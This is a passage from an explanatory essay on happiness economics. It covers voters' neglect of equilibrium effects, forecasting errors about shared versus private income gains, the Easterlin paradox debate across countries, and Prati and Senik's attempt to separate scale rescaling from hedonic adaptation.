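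Voters can make a related mistake about how other people will behave after a policy changes. Suppose two neighbours fish the same lake. If both fish lightly, they earn 9 each, and if both fish heavily, they earn 5 each. If only one fishes heavily, that neighbour earns 11 and the other earns 3. They are in the same trap as Anna and Ben, so both fish heavily and earn 5. A proposed tax would cost a light fisher 1 and a heavy fisher 4. A voter who expects her neighbour to keep fishing heavily will oppose the tax, because she would then earn at most 2 instead of 5. But under the tax, each neighbour earns more by fishing lightly whatever the other does, so both would fish lightly and earn 8.

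*The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested choices like this in a laboratory. Most participants voted against policies that had direct costs but would have left them better off once everyone adjusted. Participants also supported policies that had direct benefits but left them worse off in the end. In both cases, they underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behavior.

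Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried to design reforms that would appeal even to voters who make this mistake. Only 27.5% of participants voted for a beneficial reform when it was a tax. Support rose to 41.7% when the researchers added incentives meant to appeal even to people with mistaken beliefs about others' behaviour, and to 70% when the reform consisted only of such incentives. Most of the increase came from participants who had the bias, although the new design did not correct their beliefs.

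The woman on $100,000 makes the same kind of mistake if she pictures herself moving to the flat near the good school, because she assumes other families will keep bidding what they bid before. She could make this mistake even if she correctly predicted how she would feel about their higher incomes.

### Judging the future by today's standards

Easterlin claims that people judge the future by today's standards, based partly on Cantril's surveys. On average, people under 30 expected to be 2.2 steps higher on the ladder in five years, and people aged 50 or over 1.3 steps higher. Respondents in 36 American surveys between 1959 and 1985 also expected to rise, yet average present happiness stayed the same throughout.

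Baucells and Sarin (2007) modeled the idea in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* In each period, a person's satisfaction depends on how far her consumption is above or below a reference level, which is a weighted average of what she is used to and what her peers consume. People forecast badly because they assume their present reference level will last.

Suppose she and her peers all consume 8 units, and her habits and her peers' consumption count equally in her reference level. Her consumption then rises to 10. In the table, "later" means after she is fully used to the higher amount.

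| Situation | Reference level | Consumption above it |
|---|---|---|
| Her forecast, using today's reference level | 8 | 2 |
| Private raise, at first | 8 | 2 |
| Private raise, later | 9 | 1 |
| Shared raise, at first | 9 | 1 |
| Shared raise, later | 10 | 0 |

She makes the same forecast for both raises. For the private raise, it is right at first but becomes too high as she gets used to the money. For the shared raise, it is too high from the start because her peers' consumption has risen as well. In the long run, half of her error about the shared raise comes from overlooking her peers and half from overlooking her own habits. In this extreme version, the benefit disappears completely. But Baucells and Sarin think people hardly get used to basic goods such as food, sleep and friendship, so more of these can make them lastingly happier.

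Easterlin's evidence fits this model, but it also fits simpler explanations. People who expect to climb two steps in five years may be counting on a promotion, a marriage or better health, and some of them will be disappointed. We can't tell from Cantril's question whether they were wrong about their future circumstances or about how they would feel in them.

This optimism isn't universal either. Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2003), in *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?*, studied forecasts by East Germans between 1991 and 1999. Only 44% expected to be more satisfied in five years, while 35% expected no change and 21% expected to be less satisfied. Although more people expected an improvement than a decline overall, the reverse was true among those over 60. Easterlin's theory holds that people typically expect a better future, but most people in this sample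 didn't.

People can also overestimate a shared gain because of a focusing illusion, which is separate from the effects of other people's gains and rising aspirations. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2006) described this illusion as a tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever one is thinking about. In earlier work, Kahneman and David Schkade suggested that someone in the Midwest who considers living in California thinks mostly about how the two places differ. But when people rate their own lives, they think about more central things. A question about doubling income similarly directs attention to money, so it would inflate forecasts of both private and shared gains.

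### When forecasters compare too much

*Consuming experience* (Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) found that people gave too much weight to something outside themselves, whereas in all the research described so far they gave it too little. Harvard students first ate, or imagined eating, either good chocolate or sardines. They then ate potato chips, or imagined eating them, and marked how much they enjoyed the chips on a 143-millimetre line.

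Students who only imagined eating the chips expected to enjoy them much more after sardines (115) than after chocolate (75). Students who ate them enjoyed them about equally in both cases (94 and 97). The results were similar when the chocolate or sardines came afterwards, which rules out a lingering taste as the explanation. They were also similar when better or worse foods sat in a corner of the room and nobody mentioned them.

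Morewedge and colleagues think this happens because comparing takes attention. Someone eating a potato chip has less attention left for the chocolate she could be eating than someone only imagining the chip. To test this, they had students eat at different speeds. Students who ate one chip every 15 seconds enjoyed the chips about equally whether sardines or chocolate was on the table. Those who ate one every 45 seconds, and so had time to think, enjoyed them more beside sardines (108) than beside chocolate (75). The pace made little difference to forecasts.

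These findings weaken the assumption that forecasters always neglect comparison. They may also help explain why about half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose the lower income that put them ahead of everyone else. If these respondents imagined enjoying their advantage all day, they may have overestimated the pleasure it would bring, because they would rarely think about it.

But Morewedge and colleagues warn that satisfaction with incomes or homes may work differently. Having an income is less absorbing than eating, and a person lives with her salary for years, with many quiet moments to think about a colleague's. The food experiments also measured enjoyment in the moment, so they are a better guide to how people mispredict that enjoyment than to how they mispredict their ratings of their lives on the Cantril ladder.

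### Can both findings be right?

One hypothesis is that people neglect comparisons they aren't shown and overweight those they are. The chocolate was in plain view, while the exam questions gave little or no information about how classmates would cope. Solnick and Hemenway's question listed other people's incomes next to the respondent's own, but someone who simply imagines being richer isn't given those figures.

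This version doesn't fit all the evidence. In the trivia game, students had just spent five minutes talking to their rival, and they still gave the rival's knowledge little weight. The question about 10 extra points stated that everyone would get them. In another version of Morewedge and colleagues' experiment, the other food was a better or worse brand of potato chip, and it was right in front of the forecasters. They expected it to make almost no difference (83 after the better brand and 86 after the worse), but students who ate the chips enjoyed them much less after the better brand (75, compared with 99 after the worse).

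The results fit together better if forecasters respond to contrast rather than visibility. Chocolate and sardines are very different from potato chips, so people imagining the chips notice the difference and give it too much weight. Another brand of chips doesn't stand out, so they overlook it. A shared gain creates even less contrast, because everyone else changes in the same way as the forecaster. On this account, people would overestimate both how much they would enjoy a raise that everyone received and how much they would mind a neighbour's much larger raise.

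This is only a hypothesis, formed after the results were known, and it combines experiments that measured different things. Researchers could test it by asking comparable groups to forecast their satisfaction after a private raise, a shared raise and a raise that went only to their neighbours. They could then compare the forecasts with estimates of a + b, a and −b, respectively, to see which comparisons people overlook and which they exaggerate.

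### How direct is the evidence?

The experiments on exams, trivia and market entry are about who will win, not how anyone will feel. A student could wrongly expect a hard exam to lower her rank and still predict correctly how disappointed she would be by a C. The research on relative happiness is a little more relevant, since it deals with feelings. Windschitl and colleagues cite Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi (1999), who asked students how content they were compared with other students. The answers depended heavily on how content the students were themselves and hardly at all on how content they thought the others were. But the students were judging the present, with no change in anyone's circumstances to consider.

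A direct test would collect forecasts of satisfaction before a society-wide change and then measure satisfaction afterwards. No study seems to do exactly this. The closest is the work of Frijters and colleagues on East Germany, where the forecasts began in 1991, soon after reunification. Each year, the same survey respondents rated how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. The researchers could compare forecasts with outcomes for 2,725 East Germans.

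| Forecast made in | Average forecast for five years later | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | 0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | 0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.93 points is large, about twice the difference that Oparina and colleagues found between unemployed people and others with the same income. Young people, parents and people with little education made the largest errors. West Germans, whose lives changed much less, overestimated their satisfaction by only 0.29 points in 1991. So perhaps a third of the Eastern error was ordinary optimism, although the West was also facing the costs of reunification.

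Simple arithmetic suggests that forgetting that everyone around them would have Western incomes too can't be the main reason East Germans overestimated their future satisfaction, though the analysis doesn't test this. Even if a were zero, someone who treated a shared doubling of income as a private one would overestimate her satisfaction by only about 0.28 points. Expecting too much money can't easily account for the error either, because at 0.40 points per log unit, people would have had to expect incomes about ten times as high as the ones they got.

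Most of the error must have come from something else, such as unexpected job losses or hopes for a new country that had little to do with income. People also misjudge changes that happen only to them. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared the forecasts people made soon after a major life event with their satisfaction five years later. They found systematic errors after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, at least partly because people seemed not to foresee how much they would adapt. Such errors can arise when nobody else is going through the same change, so a wrong forecast about a shared change isn't evidence that people overlooked other people's change.

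The East Germans did learn quickly. Between the 1991 and 1994 forecasts, the average error shrank by 0.90 points, and about 0.73 of this came from lower expectations rather than better outcomes. By 1994, they had lived in the new Germany for about four years and knew more about its job market, their own reactions and how their neighbours were doing. The survey can't separate these kinds of knowledge, but the average forecast became accurate only after people had lived with the change for some time.

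## What happened when whole countries became richer

Decades of economic growth come close to an experiment that doubles every income in a country. *Income* (Layard and De Neve, 2023) reports that average happiness in the United States is no higher than it was in the 1950s, although the economy has grown rapidly since then and most Americans shared in that growth until at least the 1970s.

In 1974, Easterlin found that rich Americans were happier than poor Americans, but average happiness in the surveys he had rose for some years and then fell back, with little net change. The United States was the only country with a usable series, and one country isn't enough to show whether rising incomes make a population happier. Money might have been making Americans happier while something else made them unhappier by about as much.

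The modern version of the paradox is therefore that countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run don't gain happiness faster. Happiness can still rise, and O'Connor notes that in most countries it did. Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, sums up the paradox by saying that a person who gets richer benefits, but "if we all get richer, that won't do anything for us collectively". This summary goes a little further than the definition, because failing to find a relationship doesn't show that there is none.

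### How comparison could produce both halves

In a 2022 handbook chapter, Easterlin and O'Connor name social comparison as the main reason for the paradox. If a is zero in the comparison equation, richer people in a country are still happier than poorer ones, but growth that raises all incomes equally does not raise average happiness.

This works for people within a country, but in the paradox richer countries are also happier than poorer ones. If people compare themselves only with their compatriots and a is zero, rich countries should be no happier than poor ones. Layard and De Neve mention that people may also compare their country with the rest of the world, which could explain the difference. But then a country that grew faster than the others would gain standing and should become happier, and according to the modern paradox this doesn't happen.

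Easterlin's answer is that social policies, rather than wealth, made rich countries happier. The countries that industrialised first also had strong institutions and good schooling, and they were the first to introduce worker protections and social insurance. Germany began its social insurance in the 1880s, when income per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars. Easterlin may be right, but if so, comparison explains only part of the paradox.

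### Why short series mislead

Happiness and income usually fall together in a recession and rise together in the recovery. During the 2007–2009 recession, American happiness dropped to its lowest level on record and then improved. A researcher who looks at only a few years of data will therefore tend to find that growth makes people happier.

Suppose a country's average satisfaction is 7.0 before a recession, 6.6 at the worst point and 7.0 again eight years later, when incomes are 20% above their old peak. A survey that began at the worst point would show satisfaction rising by 0.4 points as incomes grew, but one that began at the old peak would show no gain.

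To avoid this, Easterlin and O'Connor fit a straight line through each country's happiness scores, which gives the average change per year. They then check whether the line is steeper in countries where real GDP (total output) per person grew faster on average each year. They leave out countries with fewer than 12 years of data.

When Easterlin and O'Connor lowered the minimum series length to 10 years in the Gallup data, their main estimate rose from 0.002 to 0.005 and became weakly significant. They take this as a sign that short series pick up recoveries instead of trends. But the change added only eight countries, including Yemen and the Central African Republic, where incomes and ladder scores both fell during civil wars. A few unusual countries may have affected the estimate as much as the shorter series did.

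### What the hundred years mean

Easterlin and O'Connor used two sets of surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart covered 67 countries for 12 to 39 years and measured life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Gallup covered 123 countries for 12 to 15 years. The researchers excluded countries whose surveys covered only the recovery from the end of communism, which left 54 countries in the first set and 96 in the second.

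Among those 54 countries, each extra percentage point of annual growth went with an extra 0.001 points of life satisfaction per year. Among the 96 countries in the Gallup data, the figure was 0.002. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. One more percentage point of growth every year would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point at the first rate, and 500 years at the second. The largest estimate was 0.01, for the former communist countries in the Gallup data. At that rate, it would take 100 years, which is the figure O'Connor cites in 2026.

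Growing one percentage point faster for 100 years multiplies income by about 2.7, which is one log unit. The largest estimate, a gain of one point over those 100 years, therefore amounts to 1.0 points per log unit, over twice the 0.40 that separates individuals in the same country. An effect of 0.40 would take 250 years to add one point, so the 100-year figure can't show that a shared gain is worth less than a private one. Only the smaller estimates, 0.1 and 0.2 points per log unit, suggest this.

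In a re-analysis, Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, likewise disputes that the small coefficients make growth unimportant. In an online exchange about it, O'Connor agreed that a 1% difference in income between countries also has a tiny effect, but objected that comparisons at a single moment don't show how long growth takes. An extra percentage point of growth takes about 71 years to double income, which is longer than many people live. This is a fair objection to expecting quick results from slightly faster growth, but a weaker one to a plan that promises to double incomes in ten years. O'Connor himself said that his estimates wouldn't apply to a doubling within a single year.

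### The dispute over former communist countries

Thirteen countries, among them Albania, Slovenia and Ukraine, joined the values surveys only when the economic collapse that followed communism was over or nearly over. They then grew by an average of 5.1% a year and gained 0.092 points of life satisfaction a year. The rich countries grew by 2.3% a year and gained 0.002 points a year. Including these 13 countries raises the estimate for the values surveys from 0.001 to 0.005. In the Gallup data, including all the transition countries raises it from 0.002 to 0.006, which is statistically significant.

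Easterlin and O'Connor exclude these countries for the same reason they avoid short series. People there had lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare, and a survey that begins at that point mostly measures recovery. Income had to grow by about 25% before happiness returned to its old level. Within the group of 13, the countries that grew faster didn't gain more satisfaction. Something they had in common, perhaps the return of order, seems to have raised satisfaction in all of them.

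This argument is good for Albania but weaker for some of the other countries. In the Gallup data, Easterlin and O'Connor exclude every transition country, including China, where income grew by 6% a year between 2006 and 2019 and the average ladder score rose by 0.05 points a year. China's economy had grown throughout the 1990s, so it had no collapse in output to recover from. Thirteen countries are also too few to show that growth made no difference among them. The estimates are 0.5 or 0.6 points per log unit with the transition countries included, and 0.1 or 0.2 without them.

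### The case against the paradox

Stevenson and Wolfers came to the opposite conclusion in 2008. Using many surveys from several decades, they found that richer countries were happier, with no income level above which this stopped being true. They also found that economic growth within countries was associated with rising happiness. They inferred that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison matters less. They updated this work with Daniel Sacks in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development, and Growth* (2012).

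Easterlin and O'Connor object that Sacks and colleagues used shorter series than they could have, leaving out the fifth round of the World Values Survey although it had been available for four years. As a result, most of their countries had only about a decade of data. Sacks and colleagues also split the Eurobarometer, a survey of European Union countries that began in the early 1970s, into ten-year periods, and even then the result wasn't statistically significant. These are serious faults if the question is about long-run trends.

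The evidence is still mixed when the whole Eurobarometer is used. Layard and De Neve report an estimate of 0.29 points per log unit of GDP per person, after allowing for unemployment and inflation, with a standard error of 0.17. (The standard error measures how far off an estimate may be by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) When they also allowed for changes common to all the countries in a given year, the estimate fell to 0.08. The same equation gave −0.11 in the World Values Survey, with a standard error of 0.20. Their answer to whether growth raises happiness is "sometimes yes and sometimes no".

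Differences between countries support Stevenson and Wolfers more strongly. Oparina and colleagues found that one log unit of GDP per person goes with 0.75 more points on the ladder, or about half a point for each doubling, which *economic growth and happiness* (2026) also reports. If people compare themselves only within their own country, this slope estimates *a*. It is steeper than the slope between individuals, which, taken literally, would mean that comparison has no effect.

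But rich countries differ from poor ones in much besides income. When Oparina and colleagues adjusted for the make-up of the population and for five social variables (social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption), the slope fell from 0.75 to 0.35. If growth produced the better health and cleaner government, the adjustment removes part of growth's effect on happiness. But the unadjusted slope overstates the effect of income if good government produced both the growth and the happiness. Easterlin's head-start argument is a version of this second explanation.

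### Growth in poor and rich countries

Oparina and colleagues also followed 106 countries from year to year between 2009 and 2019, and grouped them by income. The table gives ladder points per log unit, with standard errors in brackets. The first column uses household income to compare people within a country. The others use GDP per person to follow countries over time.

| Country group | Between people | Over time | Over time, with demographic and social controls |
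|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.372 (0.040) | 0.890 (0.322) | 1.085 (0.453) |
| Lower-middle income | 0.515 (0.028) | 1.877 (0.765) | 2.339 (0.611) |
| Upper-middle income | 0.528 (0.042) | 0.553 (0.060) | 0.373 (0.093) |
| High income | 0.451 (0.040) | 1.209 (0.787) | 0.268 (0.448) |

In low-income countries and both middle-income groups in the table, growth was associated with rising ladder scores, whether or not the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, the upper-middle group includes eight of the 13 former communist countries in dispute, so its estimate may partly reflect their recovery.

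For rich countries, neither estimate is statistically significant, but both are too imprecise to show that growth there has stopped making people happier. The estimate of 1.209 is more than twice the slope between individuals, and its range of plausible values runs from about −0.3 to 2.8. With all the controls, the range is about −0.6 to 1.1. Both ranges include a harmful effect, no effect and a strongly beneficial one. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge this imprecision. To support the view that growth no longer makes people much happier, they cite the flat long-run trends in the United States, Germany and Australia, which are stronger evidence for it than their own estimate for rich countries.

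The two camps disagree about poor countries even though both use Gallup's surveys. Easterlin and O'Connor's long-run estimate for 71 less-developed countries equals about 0.2 points per log unit, compared with 0.890 for low-income countries in the table. Their group is broader and includes countries as rich as Kuwait. The methods also differ, since year-to-year estimates include the effects of short booms and bad harvests.

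India is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that growth raises life satisfaction in poor countries. Its income per person grew by 6.9% a year between 2006 and 2018, yet its average ladder score fell by 0.109 points a year, or about 1.3 points in total. If each one-unit rise in log income adds 0.40 points, that growth should have added about 0.3 points. Something else must have lowered Indians' scores by far more than income could have raised them, which shows that other changes can easily outweigh the effect of growth over a dozen years.

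### Is the effect smaller over time than between people?

If comparison were the whole explanation, one log unit of growth over time should add less than a one-log-unit difference between people, because b drops out. The next table gives the main results in the same units. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and one log unit of growth means an extra percentage point of annual growth for 100 years.

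| What is compared | Points per log unit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same country and year (Gallup) | 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| Countries from year to year (Gallup, 106 countries) | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 |
| Long-run trends, Gallup, 96 countries | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Long-run trends, Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Long-run trends, values surveys, 54 countries | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
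| Long-run trends, values surveys, all 67 countries | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| European countries since the early 1970s (Eurobarometer) | 0.29 | −0.04 to 0.62 |

Three of the six estimates over time are below 0.45, as comparison predicts, and three are above it. The ranges for the three lower estimates all include both zero, the value expected if comparison cancels the whole benefit of growth, and 0.45, the value expected if it cancels none. The national trends are therefore compatible with almost any division of the 0.45 between a and b.

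The comparison also mixes two kinds of income. The first row uses the income that households report. GDP also includes public services, such as hospitals, and the profits that companies keep, and it moves with employment. Its growth can therefore affect people whose own pay hasn't changed, which could make the effect of GDP growth larger than *a* even if comparison matters a great deal. Errors in reported incomes, by contrast, make the slope between individuals look flatter than it is.

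Surveys of individuals provide more direct evidence of comparison. Layard and De Neve report regressions that include both a person's own income and the average income of people of the same sex, similar age and region. In the United States, each additional log unit of own income was associated with 0.31 more points of life satisfaction, and each additional log unit of the group's average income with 0.19 fewer. The difference, 0.12, is an estimate of *a*. The corresponding estimate is practically zero in Germany and Australia and slightly negative in Britain.

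With an a of 0.12, tripling every American's income would add about 0.13 points to average life satisfaction. Many other changes over half a century could hide a gain that small, so these results fit the flat American trend well. They have the same weakness as other studies of neighbours' incomes, though, because regions and age groups with higher incomes also differ in rents and much else.

Layard and De Neve doubt that getting used to money could explain the paradox without social comparison, because most rich people have been rich for a long time and are still happier than poor people. In their British and German regressions that included people's incomes from the previous three years, the group's income had a larger negative effect than past income, though the British estimate was imprecise. In Australia, neither had much effect.

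### Explanations other than comparison

Social comparison in its basic form can cancel the benefit of growth, but it can't make a whole country less satisfied while everyone's income rises. Life satisfaction in China fell during the 1990s despite very rapid growth. Easterlin and O'Connor attribute the fall to lost jobs and a collapsing safety net, and satisfaction recovered after the government acted on both. In Japan, by contrast, happiness was fairly stable during the 1980s boom and began to improve in the following decades, when growth was slow and the government was expanding social protection.

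Two countries could easily be exceptions, but a study of ten European countries over 35 years had a similar result. According to Oparina and colleagues, Easterlin and O'Connor found that changes in happiness were related to changes in the generosity of social welfare and not to changes in GDP. Ten countries is still a small sample, and governments that expand welfare may be doing other things that people like. Growth may also help pay for the welfare policies that raise satisfaction.

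Rising inequality can weaken the link between GDP and happiness even if nobody envies anyone, because average income can grow faster than the typical household's. If average income grows by 20% but the typical household's by only 5%, then at 0.40 points per log unit of income, the typical household gains 0.02 points instead of 0.07. A widening gap may also give people more to envy. O'Connor cites work by Malgorzata Mikucka and colleagues on 46 countries, which found that growth was more likely to go with rising satisfaction where inequality was stable or falling and where social ties and trust held up.

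Declining trust might cause some growth. Stefano Bartolini, Francesco Sarracino and others argue that people buy replacements for the shared goods they have lost. For example, parents who no longer dare to let their children play in the street may pay for a sports club and work longer hours to afford it. GDP rises, but the family is no better off. Recent studies have found that inequality, distrust and pollution are associated with higher consumption, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't establish which came first.

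Better health could be one reason why growth seems to raise life satisfaction more in poor countries. Oparina and colleagues found that most countries that became richer between 2009 and 2019 also gained years of healthy life, with large gains in low-income countries and much smaller ones in high-income countries. Social comparison would do little to cancel this benefit, since a child's survival is worth no less to parents when their neighbours' children survive too.

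Recessions may explain part of the weak long-run link between income and satisfaction. Layard and De Neve report that a fall in income lowers well-being about twice as much as an equal rise increases it. If incomes grow by 18% over several good years and then fall by 6% in a recession, they are still up roughly 12%. But if the loss counts double, well-being rises only as much as it would from a 6% gain. A country with frequent recessions could therefore grow for decades with little rise in satisfaction.

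The pain of recessions is also a problem for the basic equation, which predicts that a loss shared by everyone should hurt less than a loss someone suffers alone. Part of the reason is that some people lose their jobs in a recession while others lose nothing. Easterlin and O'Connor also suggest that when incomes fall, people stop comparing themselves with others and start comparing themselves with their own best years, because they took on mortgages and other debts when they earned more, and those payments stay the same even if their neighbours earn less too. If they are right, a reviewer who expects comparison to soften a general loss of income will underestimate how much the loss hurts.

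## Whether people feel no better or rate more strictly

Answers to the surveys behind the Easterlin paradox depend both on how satisfied people are and on what they take the numbers to mean. The same problem comes up with age. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe an experiment in which Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to match ages to labels running from "young" to "old". People divided the maximum life expectancy of the time into five intervals of 15 years. By that rule, if life expectancy rose from 75 to 100, people would call a 50-year-old "middle-aged" instead of "somewhat old".

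If people's ideas of the best possible life shift in the same way, a country's average rating can stay at 7 while its people grow more satisfied, which would be rescaling. The alternative explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which rising standards cancel the gain in satisfaction and the flat average is correct.

### Two formulas for one flat line

The two readings differ in where standards enter the formula. Let c be a person's circumstances, s her standards, h the satisfaction she feels, and f the step that turns the feeling into a number. Prati and Senik then write, in slightly different symbols:

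- Hedonic treadmill: rating = f(h(c, s))
- Rescaling: rating = f(h(c), s)

In the first formula, higher standards make her less satisfied with the same life. In the second, she is as satisfied as before but rates more strictly.

For rescaling, they use the rule rating = (h − k) / d, where h is her satisfaction on the original scale, k is the number of points by which the bottom of the scale has risen, and d is the new scale's length divided by the old one's. Suppose h is 8. If the best possible life improves enough to lengthen the scale by a tenth and the worst stays the same, k is 0, d is 1.1, and she reports 8 / 1.1, or about 7.3. If the best and worst possible lives both improve by 2 points, k is 2, d is 1, and she reports 6. She feels the same in both cases. Under the treadmill explanation, a fall from 8 to 6 would mean that she had become less satisfied.

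Both formulas can produce the same ratings, so ratings alone can't show which is right. In a study of a New Zealand migration lottery, successful applicants had higher real incomes and reported a higher position than before they moved, but no higher well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. But migrants who had adopted New Zealand standards and felt no better would have given the same answers.

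The comparison weight, b, is ambiguous too. Prati and Senik point out that people may learn from others what the best possible life looks like without feeling jealous. If a neighbour's new kitchen lowers a woman's rating only because it changes her idea of the best possible life, b measures how much more strictly she rates her life, not how disappointed she is. A shared gain would then raise her satisfaction by a + b but her rating by only a.

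Part of b must reflect more than stricter rating. In the Finnish experiment, people who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought went on to earn more, and someone who had only started rating more strictly would have no reason to ask for a raise. A family that loses a flat near a good school has also suffered a real loss, however it rates its life. But in Kenya, people rated their lives lower when their neighbours received cash, while their happiness and stress did not change, which is what we would expect if they were only rating more strictly.

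### Rebuilding the American series

Researchers need more than current ratings to separate how people feel from how they report it. Cantril's interviewers, and later Gallup's, also asked Americans which step of the ladder they had stood on five years earlier. People answered both questions in one interview, so they presumably judged both by the same standard. Prati and Senik compiled the answers given from 1959 to 2008 and grouped them into ten five-year periods.

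In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.59 on average. In the next period, people rated their current lives 6.81 but their lives five years earlier only 5.92, which is 0.67 below the 1959 rating. The researchers attribute 0.12 of this difference to faulty memory and the other 0.55 to an upward shift in the scale, so the 6.81 becomes 7.36 on the 1959 scale. They repeat the calculation for each later period and add the new shift to the earlier ones. In the version where the scale stretches, they divide 6.59 by the sum of 5.92 and 0.12 to get a stretch of 1.09, then multiply the stretches from each period together.

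| Period | Reported rating | Recalled rating, five years earlier | Rebuilt, if the scale shifts | Rebuilt, if it stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1963 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–1968 | 6.81 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 7.43 |
| 1984–1988 | 6.50 | 5.86 | 10.15 | 11.68 |
| 2004–2008 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

The rebuilt series can pass 10 because it keeps the 1959 scale, whose top step was the best life people could imagine then. By 2008, satisfaction in the rebuilt series was 1.9 or 2.6 times its starting value, depending on the version, while output per person was 2.7 times its starting value. Reported ratings show no clear trend within any of the three sets of surveys that make up the series.

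The 0.12 comes from a test in January 2024. About 1,600 Americans rated their lives on the ladder, and two weeks later they said where they had stood at the time of the first rating. On average they recalled a score 0.12 below the one they had given. The scale can hardly change in two weeks, so the researchers treat the whole gap as memory error and assume it is the same size over five years.

The size of the rise depends a good deal on that assumption. In the shifting version, the old ratings cancel out, so the rebuilt rise is the sum of the nine improvements that people reported, minus nine memory corrections. Those improvements average 0.80 points, so the rise would disappear if the true memory error over five years were also 0.80. Prati and Senik still found a rise with errors of up to 0.60, but at 0.60 the shifting version would end at about 8.4 instead of 12.7.

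### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

If people always thought their lives were improving, the method would push every series upward. Prati and Senik therefore looked at bad years. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, average life ratings in three-quarters of the countries surveyed were at least as high as in the three years before, while cases of major anxiety and depression rose by about 25% worldwide.

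Germans rated their lives at 7.69 on average in 2020, slightly above the 7.61 of 2019. But when respondents to the same survey looked back in 2022, they rated 2019 at 7.17 on average and 2020 at 6.58. The rebuilt German series falls by about 0.6 points in 2020. Since everyone recalled those years on the 2022 scale, the series consists only of the remembered scores plus 0.12. Germans in 2022 may have remembered how they felt, or remembered the lockdowns and concluded that they must have felt bad.

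The French were surveyed during the pandemic, which avoids that problem. They rated their satisfaction at 6.72 in 2020, up from 6.60 the year before. But they also remembered the previous year as 6.72, so they felt no improvement, as they had in every other year from 2016 to 2023. The rebuilt series falls from 6.72 to 6.61, but this drop is no larger than the memory correction, which the researchers had estimated from Americans. The French data are better evidence that people stopped feeling the usual improvement than that their satisfaction fell.

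The Ukrainian case is much starker. The average rating was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after the full-scale Russian invasion. Ukrainians interviewed in 2023 rated their lives of five years earlier at 6.56. On the 2018 scale, satisfaction in 2023 would be 3.26 if the scale shrank and 2.66 if it shifted down. It is hard to believe that the war made no difference to how people felt, so something must have kept the ratings up. Rescaling is a good explanation, and a change in who answered could be another, since millions had fled the country by 2023.

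### Do people remember how satisfied they were?

The method works only if people recall how satisfied they were in the past. Easterlin thinks they instead recall their past circumstances and judge them by present standards, much as he thinks they judge their future circumstances. Suppose a woman shared a cold flat five years ago and rated her satisfaction 7 at the time, because she was content. She now remembers the flat, would hate to live there today, and rates her past satisfaction 5. On this account she really has adapted, and the gap between 5 and 7 is not evidence of rescaling.

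The two-week test can't detect this mistake, because hardly anyone's circumstances change in two weeks. Someone who inferred her satisfaction from her flat the first time would infer it from the same flat the second time. The mistake Easterlin has in mind would appear only over longer periods, when lives and standards have had time to change.

Prati and Senik checked whether errors in remembering income, rather than satisfaction, grow with time. In March 2025, they asked 557 people in Britain what they had earned one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what the same people had reported in 2024 and 2023. The average error differed by only 0.03 of an income bracket between the two years. The researchers chose income because it is measured in pounds, so rescaling can't affect the result. But Easterlin's account is also compatible with people remembering their incomes correctly,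 because in his account the mistake comes afterwards, when they work out how satisfied they must have been.

The researchers' own earlier work raises another difficulty. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) studied Britons who rated their lives from 1 to 7 every year and also said whether they were more or less satisfied than a year before. By their estimates, a typical woman who gave a 6 two years running had a 34% chance of saying she had become more satisfied and less than a 5% chance of saying she had become less satisfied. For a woman who gave a 3 both times, the two figures were almost exactly reversed. They interpret this as a memory bias that depends on how people feel today, and *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) reports the same asymmetry among more than 60,000 adults in four countries.

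If memory works like this, the same correction shouldn't be applied to everyone, because satisfied people remember the past as worse than it was and dissatisfied people remember it as better. The average Ukrainian in 2023 was below the middle of the ladder and may well have overrated life before the war, in which case the true fall was smaller than the reconstructed one. The asymmetry doesn't rule out rescaling, though, because people who give a 6 are more likely than others to have had a good year, and their satisfaction may have risen along with their standards.

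The 2020 paper also assumed a stable scale and offered some evidence for it. In 2016, over 11,000 Germans picked one of nine line drawings to represent their satisfaction during the previous ten years. For each drawing, the average yearly ratings of the people who chose it followed its shape quite closely, especially when the line went steadily up or down. A large drift in the scale should have made the ratings differ from the drawings, but a slow one might not have, because the drawings had no numbers.

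One argument for the new measure in the 2026 paper is that it is more closely linked to events in people's lives than ratings are. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or a cleared debt explained 2.8% of the changes in ratings over a year, but 10% or 11% of the changes in rebuilt satisfaction. In German data from the 1980s, having a child was associated with a fall of 0.15 points in ratings and a rise of 0.05 or 0.20 in the rebuilt measure, though only the larger rise was statistically significant. This would fit parents becoming happier while also raising their standards.

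But Easterlin's account also predicts a closer link. A man who has just found work will say he was miserable a year ago if he judges last year by remembering that he was unemployed. The rebuilt change also comes mostly from two answers in a single interview, whereas the change in ratings compares two interviews a year apart, each affected by the respondent's mood on the day. The link could therefore be closer partly because the rebuilt change is less noisy.

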